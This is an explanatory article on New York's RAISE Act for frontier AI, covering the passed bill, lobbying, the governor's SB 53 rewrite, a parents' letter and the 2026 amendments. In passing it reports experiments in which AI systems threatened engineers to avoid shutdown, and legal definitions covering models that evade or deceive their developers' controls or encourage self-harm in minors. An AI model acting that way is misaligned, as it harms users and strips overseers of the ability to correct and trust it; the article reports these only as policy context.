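# The New York parents' letter on the RAISE Act and the amendments that followed

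## The bill New York passed and the governor's proposed rewrite, June to December 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, the legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators then amend it. A week before she signed, more than 150 New York parents wrote to ask her to sign the bill as passed. She had just proposed replacing its entire text with the wording of a California law, SB 53.

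### What the passed bill required

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, according to the legislative record in Open States' *S 6953* (2025). The reported votes were 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. New York calls each revised version of a bill a print. The houses voted on print B, dated 9 June, which was much lighter than the previous one. The provisions below come from the copy of print B in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation.

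The duties applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A frontier model was ordinarily one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a computing cost above $100 million. Only the final training run counted towards that cost, at average market prices for cloud computing, so earlier experiments and salaries were excluded. Universities doing academic research were exempt. In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), an analysis written the week after passage, MultiState expected the tests to cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and hardly anyone else. Developers based outside New York were covered if their models operated there.

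The bill also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities at much lower cost. A model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Companies make the cheap versions of their own flagship models this way, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing it with ChatGPT. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (2025) that the clause was meant to keep companies like DeepSeek under New York's rules. It's unclear whether it would have worked, because under print B a firm that had only distilled other companies' models still had to spend more than $100 million in total on frontier models before it counted as a large developer.

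Everything in the bill turned on "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come about by one of two routes:

- someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a serious enough crime (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence) if a person did it.

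If a person caused the damage, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. Harm to one child from a chatbot fell far below this threshold.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put in place a written safety and security protocol. It had to describe the protections against critical harm and the cybersecurity around the model, name the senior staff responsible, and set out in detail how the company tested for danger, including whether someone could misuse or modify the model and whether it could evade its developer's control. The company had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which could ask for a nearly complete copy.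 The company had to review the protocol every year. It also had to keep records of its tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

The bill also barred large developers from using a frontier model, or making it available to others, where that would carry an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. In print B, this ban did not depend on the developer's own assessment of the risk, although MultiState described it as a ban on models that the developer itself determined to be too risky. An attorney general who thought the risk unreasonable could therefore have brought a case against a company whose own tests had found no problems, which partly explains why the industry disliked the ban so much.

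Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Actual critical harm counted as a safety incident. Other events counted only if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These were the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), unauthorised use, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue. The law would have taken effect 90 days after enactment (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025).

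The bill had lost two major provisions by the time of the vote. Print A had required an annual independent audit and protected employees who raised alarms about critical harm. Developers had objected to the cost of audits and doubted their usefulness. Bores told MultiState that the employee protections were removed because existing state labor law covered most or all of the same conduct.

### The case for a veto

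In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores wrote that when companies skip safety steps and reach the market first, their rivals come under pressure to do the same. Voluntary promises had not held, he wrote, and he argued that legal minimum standards would relieve this pressure for all companies at once.

Opponents mostly accepted the bill's aim but objected to its approach. In a joint letter published as R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), trade groups including Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance asked for rules against specific misuses of AI instead of rules on the underlying models.

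The AI Alliance spoke for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and alter. Its members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Hugging Face, according to the Verge report *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. In its letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) argued that these developers cannot foresee or control what others do with a model after its release. It said that duties to anticipate misuse would therefore amount to a ban on large open models in New York, and that the state's startups would lose tools they now get free. It also called the 10^26 threshold a bad proxy for risk, because developers keep building more capable models with less computing.

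Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, had an answer to part of this. It pointed out that the cybersecurity duties covered only models within the developer's control, and that the bill had no provisions on responsibility for derivative models. Both statements fit print B. But "deploying" a model included making it available for copying and modification, and a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The release ban would have weighed more on a decision to offer a model for download than on a service the company could switch off, so the Alliance's complaint had some merit, even if "ban" was too strong.

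NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, wrote to Hochul five days after the vote. In *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) objected that differing state laws would make compliance very difficult for a technology sold across state lines. He argued that the bill punished developers for other people's misuse, though nobody holds a carmaker liable for a speeding driver, and that terms like "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce" were too vague to obey. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had found that a California law compelled speech by making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their own websites, and Hedger raised a First Amendment objection that a duty to describe methods of reducing critical harm also compelled speech.

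Some of these points are stronger than others. The speeding-driver comparison leaves out the three conditions that print B attached to harm by third parties, and the fines were for breaking the developer's own duties. The western court that decided *Bonta* doesn't bind judges in New York, and an objection to compelled safety documents would also apply to California's SB 53. The vagueness objection is harder to dismiss. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, who was not campaigning for a veto, said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable".

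Some opponents objected to provisions that had already been removed from the bill. Investors including the venture capitalist Ron Conway focused much of their letter, published in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, on the annual audits. The computer industry association CCIA (2025) told Hochul on 17 June that the bill would take away legal protections developers used to manage the risk of third-party misuse. Print A voided contracts that shifted liability to users, but print B had dropped that clause.

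### California's law as the alternative

In a statement on 18 June, Tech:NYC (2025), the New York technology industry's lobby, warned in general terms of heavy compliance burdens, especially for startups, though very few startups spend $100 million on training. By the autumn it had a specific request.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and contested AI safety bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the first US law on frontier AI and summed up as "trust but verify". Large developers must publish their frameworks for handling catastrophic risk and report safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers and expands access to cloud computing for researchers and small firms. It does not ban the release of models, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

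Bores and Gounardes saw SB 53 as the least a state should require, and they wanted New York to build on it. They also had a practical reason to go further, because SB 53 already bound the big developers and a New York copy would change little for them. The RAISE Act's spending test would also have covered a company with a huge training budget and no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever.

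Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, drew the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. If New York adopted California's framework, she said in City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, the two states would have created a national standard while Congress did nothing. That is a serious argument for companies and regulators, but the national standard would also lack anything California had left out.

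### Money on both sides

Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. Its contracts with lobbying firms totaled more than $250,000. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads included a form letter for readers to send to the governor. Alphabet and Meta also focused their state lobbying on AI regulation bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

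Bores, meanwhile, was running for Congress in Manhattan. In mid-November, Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend without limit if it stays independent of candidates), named him as its first target. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections. Three weeks later, it said it would spend $10 million or more on his race, according to *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026). Its affiliate Think Big ran the first attack ad in the second week of December. The ad said the RAISE Act would crush innovation, lead to job losses and fail to keep people safe. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on it, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

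The primary was more than six months off. Lapowsky suggested that the ad's timing might have had Hochul's decision in view, and one of her anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor. Nobody has produced evidence for that. (Bores lost the primary in June 2026, after AI safety groups had spent $19 million for him and Leading the Future $8 million against him, as Fortune (2026) reported. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.)

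Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, took money from both camps. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, wrote that Conway and Tech:NYC each held a fundraiser for her, and Lapowsky reported that one held by Bores raised $250,000. Dayen's sources suggested that she had put off deciding on the bill to collect from each side for as long as possible. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. The delay alone is weak evidence of that motive, because contentious bills in New York nearly always wait until December.

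### The redline

The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill once the legislature presents it to her. If she does neither while the legislature is in session, the bill becomes law. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto. By long custom, legislators don't present a passed bill until the governor's office asks for it, as Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed* explains. Her staff hear from supporters and opponents in the meantime and tend to call for the hardest bills last. In 2025 she had more than 850 bills to act on, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025).

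A governor who wants a different bill can also negotiate. Her office marks up the text and sends this version, called the redline, to the legislators as an opening offer. She can't impose any of the changes herself, though Dayen compared the process to a line-item veto. If she, the Assembly and the Senate reach a deal, she signs the bill as passed, and the legislature later passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes it. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, adds that the talks are closed to the public, that the original text is the law until the amendment is signed, and that the deal is only an informal agreement. The group knew of no case in which anyone had broken one. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any governor before her, on roughly one bill in seven by MultiState's count.

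The governor's redline of the RAISE Act went out on Tuesday 9 December. It dropped the release ban and replaced the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53.

Reports that week disagreed about how long the governor had to sign or veto the bill. According to Open States, the bill reached her on 9 December. Ten days from then, not counting the Sunday, ends on the 20th, the deadline Lapowsky gave. City & State wrote that she had called up the bill on Monday the 8th, which would make the deadline the 19th. Dayen gave the 19th as the end of negotiations and 31 December as the last day to sign or veto. The 31 December date looks like a mistake, since the longer 30-day period applies in practice only to bills sent from 22 December on.

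The sponsors' allies objected to the redline. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling, and another saw little difference between signing the rewrite and vetoing the bill. For the largest companies there was little difference, because they already had to follow the same rules in California, although New York's attorney general would have gained the power to penalise them. According to the same sources, the rewrite went further than the industry's local lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked, since the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's in talks with lawmakers. Hochul's office would not discuss the details and said only that New York was leading with "common-sense laws" in the absence of federal action.

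Legislators understood the governor's rewrite to be her final offer. Three people with knowledge of the talks told City & State that neither side would compromise, and that if the offer was final, she would probably veto the bill.

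## The parents' letter of 12 December 2025

Governor Kathy Hochul's redline of the RAISE Act went out on a Tuesday, and *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) reported its contents that Thursday. On Friday 12 December, more than 150 New York parents wrote to ask her to sign the act as the legislature had passed it.

### Organisers and signatories

Two advocacy groups organised the letter: ParentsTogether Action, which campaigns on behalf of families, and the Tech Oversight Project, which wants stricter rules for the biggest technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) credited both groups in a statement eight days later, but neither is among the signatories. The PDF published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025) ends with 159 entries for individual parents. Most consist of a first name, an initial and a town, and 35 have no place. One name appears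 twice with the same town, which could be a duplicate or two people, but more than 150 parents signed either way.

Some of the parents (they didn't say how many) had lost children to what they called the harms of AI chatbots and social media. One who spoke publicly was Mary Rodee, a teacher from Potsdam in the far north of the state and presumably the "Mary R." of Potsdam at the top of the list. WRVO (2024) reported that her son, Riley Basford, took his own life in 2021 at 15, after falling victim to a sextortion scam (blackmail over sexual images) on Facebook. She had since campaigned for child safety laws in Albany and Washington. In North Country Now's *Potsdam mother frustrated by inaction of lawmakers*, she complained that social media companies were spending millions of dollars lobbying against a law that would protect children.

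She had much the same complaint about AI. "Why do they get to fight safety protocols?" she asked in an interview for WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill*. She said people shouldn't be able to do things in apps that they can't do on the street, and she hoped parents would have a stronger voice than the industry's groups. Her son's death involved social media rather than a chatbot, but the parents based most of their argument on social media.

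### The parents' argument

The parents wrote that technology companies had pushed algorithmic social media on the public without oversight, and that young people's mental health and schooling had suffered as a result. In many cases, they said, the companies had known about the harm and done nothing, and they had consistently fought regulation. The parents warned that companies were now putting frontier AI into products that millions of minors use, and said New York had a chance to act earlier than it had with social media. A coalition letter of 17 November, which the Tech Oversight Project also signed, had made the same comparison.

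It's a good argument for acting early, and for disclosure in particular, since the parents' grievance was that companies had kept quiet about what they knew. It's a weaker argument for this bill, because social media harmed millions of children individually, while the RAISE Act was about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses.

The parents called the bill's requirements "minimalist guardrails". Companies would have to write, publish and follow safety plans, test for extreme risks, and report serious incidents, much as other high-risk industries already do. The parents overstated the spending threshold when they said the rules would apply only to companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set it at $100 million of computing in total, over any number of years. The parents were right that the bill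 created no new bureaucracy, because it left enforcement to the attorney general.

The parents also complained that several major AI developers were pressing lawmakers to weaken or kill the bill while claiming to support safety standards at global summits. They cited Transformer's October article on the fight over the bill, but the opponents it named were trade associations and a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Bores told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the top AI companies and that some had offered "very substantive engagement". He blamed venture capital groups that had ignored the drafts and were now paying for the opposition. Bloomberg Government's report on lobbying by Alphabet and Meta, published nine days before the letter, was better evidence for the parents' complaint.

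According to the parents, Leading the Future, the super PAC attacking Bores, believed that companies should police themselves and not have to disclose catastrophic failures. In its ad, however, the group criticized a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, and its spokesperson told WSHU that it wanted a consistent national framework.

The parents concluded that companies that fight transparency rules "are telling on themselves". They argued that a company confident that its products would not encourage children to hurt themselves would welcome the chance to prove it through testing. But the testing in the bill was for critical harm, and a company could be willing to test its models and still object to a release ban that depended on the word "unreasonable".

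### A request that left out the redline

The parents asked Hochul at the start and end of the letter to sign the bill as passed. Hayden Field of The Verge reported this as a request to sign "without changes". WSHU reported it as "minimal changes", which may reflect what the campaigners would have accepted, but that is not in the letter. The parents plainly meant that no chapter amendment should follow. Three days later, the Tech Oversight Project made this explicit in the full headline of its press release, *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025), by asking Hochul to sign the bill and "Not Water It Down".

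Yet the parents never mentioned the redline. They didn't explain why California's wording would be worse for New York, and they mentioned SB 53 only once, favorably, to say that the RAISE Act was like it. The most likely explanation is timing. Collecting 159 signatures takes a while, and the newest article they cited dates from 24 November, two weeks before the redline went out. The parents seem to have been answering people who wanted a veto, but Hochul had proposed something else by the time the letter arrived.

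### Would the bill have stopped a chatbot that encourages self-harm?

The parents wrote that if a company discovered a "catastrophic failure mode" in a model, the bill would forbid the model's release until the company had fixed the problem. Their first example was a model that encourages self-harm in minors. This was surely the most important sentence in the letter for parents, but it is doubtful that it described the bill accurately.

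The release ban applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A chatbot of this kind would therefore have had to threaten at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, since the alternative test of $1 billion in damage hardly fits the example. The harm would also have had to come either from a weapon, which the example doesn't involve, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

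The passed bill's definition did not require all the victims to come from one event, whereas SB 53 counts only harm "arising from a single incident", according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An attorney general could therefore have tried to add up separate cases under the passed bill. If ten million minors used a chatbot, 100 deaths or serious injuries would mean one for every 100,000 of them.

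The lawyer could also name the crimes. In New York, intentionally causing or aiding a suicide is manslaughter (New York State Senate, *Manslaughter in the second degree*), and intentionally causing or aiding a suicide attempt is a lesser felony (FindLaw, *Promoting a suicide attempt*). The lawyer would not have to show that software can commit a crime, because the bill required only that the conduct would be a crime if a human did it. No employee reads a chatbot's replies before a child sees them, so the model arguably acts without human intervention. If the company argued that the child had caused the injury, the case could still meet the bill's conditions for harm by third parties, because the company could hardly call the result unforeseeable if its own tests had exposed the problem.

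This argument has several weak points. A court might well count the child's part in every exchange as meaningful human intervention. Both suicide offences require intent, and it's hard to say what intent a human who produced the chatbot's words would have had. Recklessly causing a death is also manslaughter, which avoids this problem for deaths but not for injuries. Self-harm that isn't a suicide attempt falls outside both offences. The attorney general would also have to show an unreasonable risk of at least 100 such cases from the model, and persuade a judge that the definition was meant to cover them even though its other half is about nuclear and biological weapons.

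The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, had not presented it as a child safety measure either. A month before the letter, he and Wayne Spence, who leads a public employees' union, published *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* in the Buffalo News (Bores and Spence, 2025). The article warned about models that could help develop viruses and about experiments in which AI systems threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. It did not mention children.

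The parents' claim was therefore arguable but not safe to rely on. The amendments later ruled out the reading that supported it by adopting California's "single incident" wording, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The parents' other two examples fit the passed bill better. The ban was meant for models that gave real help with bioweapons. A model that evaded its own safety checks would have been covered if the evasion created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

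The parents didn't mention an existing New York law that was much closer to their concern. Since 5 November 2025, that law has required companies offering AI companions (systems that simulate a human relationship with the user) to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Hochul had reminded AI companies of the law in an open letter a month before the parents wrote to her (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). However, the law doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, and it doesn't cover every chatbot a child might use.

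In October 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot, joined 153 others in asking California Governor Newsom to sign two bills on children's online safety, one of them specifically about chatbots, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety* (2025). In June 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) backed a separate New York bill on chatbots and children.

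### Reporting, mandates and secrecy

The parents told Hochul that companies would have to report dangerous failures to the attorney general before releasing their models. The passed bill had no such rule. It required companies to send their redacted safety protocols before release and to report incidents within 72 hours of learning of them, whether or not the model was already on the market.

The state might never have learned of a worrying test result. Companies had to keep detailed records of their tests, but the bill didn't require them to send those records to anyone. If, during testing, a model gave expert advice on making a virus, that counted as a safety incident only if it also fitted one of the listed events, such as a critical failure of the model's controls.

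Later in the letter, the parents described the bill more accurately when they wrote that companies would notify the attorney general on discovering "critical safety incidents". They put the phrase in quotation marks, but it comes from California's law. The New York bill as passed used a broader term, "safety incident". It would have counted the theft of a model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whereas California counts such a theft only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

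The parents also assured Hochul that the bill, like SB 53, relied on transparency "rather than prescriptive mandates". That description had some basis, since Transformer had also called it "primarily a transparency bill" and companies could design their own tests. But the bill required "appropriate safeguards" before a model's deployment and banned the release of models that were too dangerous. These were mandates, even if they left the method to the company, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. The parents had praised the release ban a few paragraphs earlier.

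The parents had described the ban a little too narrowly, as covering dangers that a company discovers. The bill's text did not require the company to have discovered the danger. Bores described the ban in the same way as the parents, telling WSHU that companies whose own testing showed an unreasonable risk shouldn't release the model. He compared them with tobacco companies that knew cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them.

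The comparison with SB 53 was probably the inaccuracy in the letter that most damaged the parents' case. If the two laws really worked alike, Hochul could replace the RAISE Act's terms with SB 53's and lose very little. The main provision the redline removed was the release ban, which lobbyists had been urging her to drop as vague, according to WSHU.

The parents wrote that a developer that discovered an extreme safety problem could "simply keep it secret", which was close to the truth at the time. But SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) noted, less than three weeks after the letter. Since then, developers have had to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.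 The largest developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

That still leaves much room for secrecy. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

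"New Yorkers deserve to know the truth", the parents wrote, but the passed bill wouldn't have done much better at informing them. Incident reports would have gone to the attorney general and the homeland security division, and the bill didn't require either to publish anything. The bill also wouldn't have taken effect until March 2026, even if Hochul had signed it that week.

### Other appeals that week

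Two students, Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, made a similar appeal in the Buffalo News on 14 December, under the headline "Students face rules. Why don't AI companies?" They asked Hochul to hold AI companies to the same standards of accountability as students, and argued that New York had to lead while Washington stalled. The Tech Oversight Project promoted their article alongside the parents' letter in its press release the next day.

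Around 9 December, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety, asked New Yorkers to phone the governor's office and defend the parts of the bill that went beyond California's SB 53. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* listed the release ban, the coverage of companies with no revenue, the clause on distilled models, the shorter reporting deadline, and fines of up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. It acknowledged that the differences were small and that California was stricter in places, with a threshold of 50 casualties instead of 100. The post made the case against California's wording that the parents' letter needed, but it had no one like Mary Rodee behind it.

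Hochul said little in public about her plans for the bill. On 8 December she had told reporters that New York was "an AI supportive state" and that it would be devastating if the federal government stopped states from protecting their citizens. The week after the letter, before a Friday deadline, her spokesperson told WSHU only that the governor remained committed to advancing AI responsibly as she reviewed the bill.

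## The December deal and the amendments of March 2026

Legislators had taken Governor Hochul's redline of 9 December for a final offer, but the stalemate ended on 19 December, when she signed the RAISE Act after agreeing to keep most of the Californian wording and add some of theirs. They agreed on the revised bill the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Bores credited a week of negotiations among himself, Gounardes and the governor, but didn't explain why she had changed her position.

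### The approval memo

Hochul gave her reasons in a memo accompanying her signature, writing that the passed bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). NetChoice had made much the same complaint in June about terms like "unreasonable risk". This was a fair criticism of the release ban, but the replacement text is specific mainly about what companies must write down. It lists ten topics for a safety plan and lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

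The memo described the agreement with legislators as "certain clarifications", although it meant repealing and rewriting the whole text. The longer extract from the memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists published safety frameworks, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a new state office. Hochul also promised that if someone unconnected with a developer had modified its model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what it knew. Developers of open models had worried about this situation. The amendments do not include the promise, but they do not stop a developer from adding such a caveat.

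### Passage, and an eight-day gap

On 19 December, Hochul signed the text the legislature had passed in June, which was literally what the parents had asked her to do. The changes had to wait for a chapter amendment, the follow-up bill that carries out such a deal.

Lawmakers introduced that bill the day before the 2026 session opened (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). It was A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. The Senate passed its version on 28 January. The Assembly took up the Senate's bill in place of its own and passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026)).

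By then the original may already have been in force. Its last clause set the effective date at the ninetieth day after it became law on 19 December, which was 19 March. S8828 moved the date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after 19 March. On the plain wording of the two texts, the law the parents wanted, including the release ban, was in effect for those eight days.

That is a calculation from the texts, and the legal commentary doesn't settle it. In December, Berman and Oberfield expected the law to be enforceable in the spring. Later summaries, such as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), give the January date and don't mention the gap. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, including transparency obligations* (2026) gives 19 March as the date of entry into force, but it describes the amended text, which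 Hochul hadn't signed by then, and offers no explanation. The gap probably had no practical effect, since both houses had already voted to replace the text.

### The four texts compared

The comparison below uses the New York State Senate's copy of print B for the passed bill and S8828, the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for the amended Act. The SB 53 column draws on Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The redline column is less certain because it relies on what unnamed sources told Lapowsky and Dayen.

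| | Passed bill | Redline | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models | Main duties: frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Main duties: same revenue test. Lighter duties: all frontier developers | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
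| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Presumably as SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | As SB 53 |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reportable incident | Critical harm, or a listed event (such as theft of weights) that gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Only harm that has already happened, according to Lapowsky | Three kinds of actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher risk | As SB 53 |
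| Deadline | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having a reasonable belief in it | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that it happened or having a reasonable belief in it; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
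| Injunctions | Yes | Not reported | None listed by Gluck | None |
| Regulator | Attorney general and homeland security division receive reports; attorney general sues | Attorney general sues; no other details reported | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; California's attorney general sues | DFS office receives reports and makes rules; attorney general sues |

### What legislators won back

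The clearest gain over the redline was the 72-hour deadline, which came with a rule that companies must report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has happened.

City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that legislators also changed the wording on safety plans. California asks large developers to describe how they "approach" a list of risks and precautions, while New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same list. Gluck doubted that the change of verb would make much practical difference. The words "in detail" may matter more, because the attorney general can fine a company that fails to publish a compliant document, and a few pages of generalities arguably wouldn't comply.

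The new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) could matter most. It can write rules to carry out the Act, and it may consider making companies report or publish more than the Act requires, such as information gathered after an incident. California's legislature gave its agencies no similar power, and the department that reviews SB 53's definitions can only recommend changes. DFS has regulated cybersecurity in the financial industry for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggested that it might seek a similar leading role in AI. Because the new office's extra powers concern information, it probably could not restore the release ban by regulation.

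Large developers must also register with the office, pay a share of its costs and disclose their owners. A private company must name everyone who holds at least 5%, or has held that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and few will have any. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, and the penalty for doing so is $1,000 a day. This is the only outright ban left in the Act, and a company can avoid it by filing and paying.

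Some improvements on the passed bill came with California's text, without bargaining. Companies must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and the largest must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which the passed bill hadn't required. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

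### What they gave up

Besides the release ban, legislators gave up the test based on computing costs, the clause on distilled models and the duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place. They also gave up the attorney general's right to see a nearly complete copy of a company's safety plan, and they cut the maximum fines by 90%. Cooley also counts independent audits and whistleblower protection among the losses, but legislators had removed both before the June vote. New York left out California's whistleblower protection when it copied the rest of that state's law.

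A less noticed change narrowed the crimes covered when a model acts without human oversight. The bill as passed covered a wide range, but the amended Act covers only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. Manslaughter isn't on the list, which further weakens the argument that the law might apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide.

In place of the release ban, the Act requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can fine it for failing to. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before release. If a company writes that it won't release a model capable of expert help with bioweapons until outside testers have approved the safeguards, and then releases one without their approval, it has broken the law. That violation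 would probably be easier to prove than an "unreasonable risk", because the company wrote the standard itself.

But a company that writes its own standard can write a weak one. The Act doesn't require it to promise to hold any model back, and a company that has made such a promise can drop it as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general also can't use the Act to stop a release. Gluck lists injunctions among the remedies, but the section on violations in S8828 provides only for fines. (The Act doesn't affect remedies under other laws, so it may be possible to stop a release under one of those.) The new rule therefore replaces the ban only for the companies that least needed one, those that have made firm commitments and want to keep them.

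S8828 does not make developers liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable, although Bloomberg Law reported that it would. Under the Act, the attorney general can sue a large developer only for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework.

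The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that the amended Act can fine, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation and 0.6% for each later one, down from 2% and 6% in the passed bill. At $10 billion in revenue, the maximum for a repeat violation is 0.03%. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but a company that wanted to release a valuable model early could treat the fine as a minor expense. The sponsors still did better than Hochul's opening offer, which capped every fine at $1 million.

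### Stolen weights, and a developer with no sales

If hackers copied the weights of a model that its developer knew could help with biological weapons, the theft would very likely have counted as a safety incident under the bill as passed, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the homeland security division, or risk a fine of up to $10 million.

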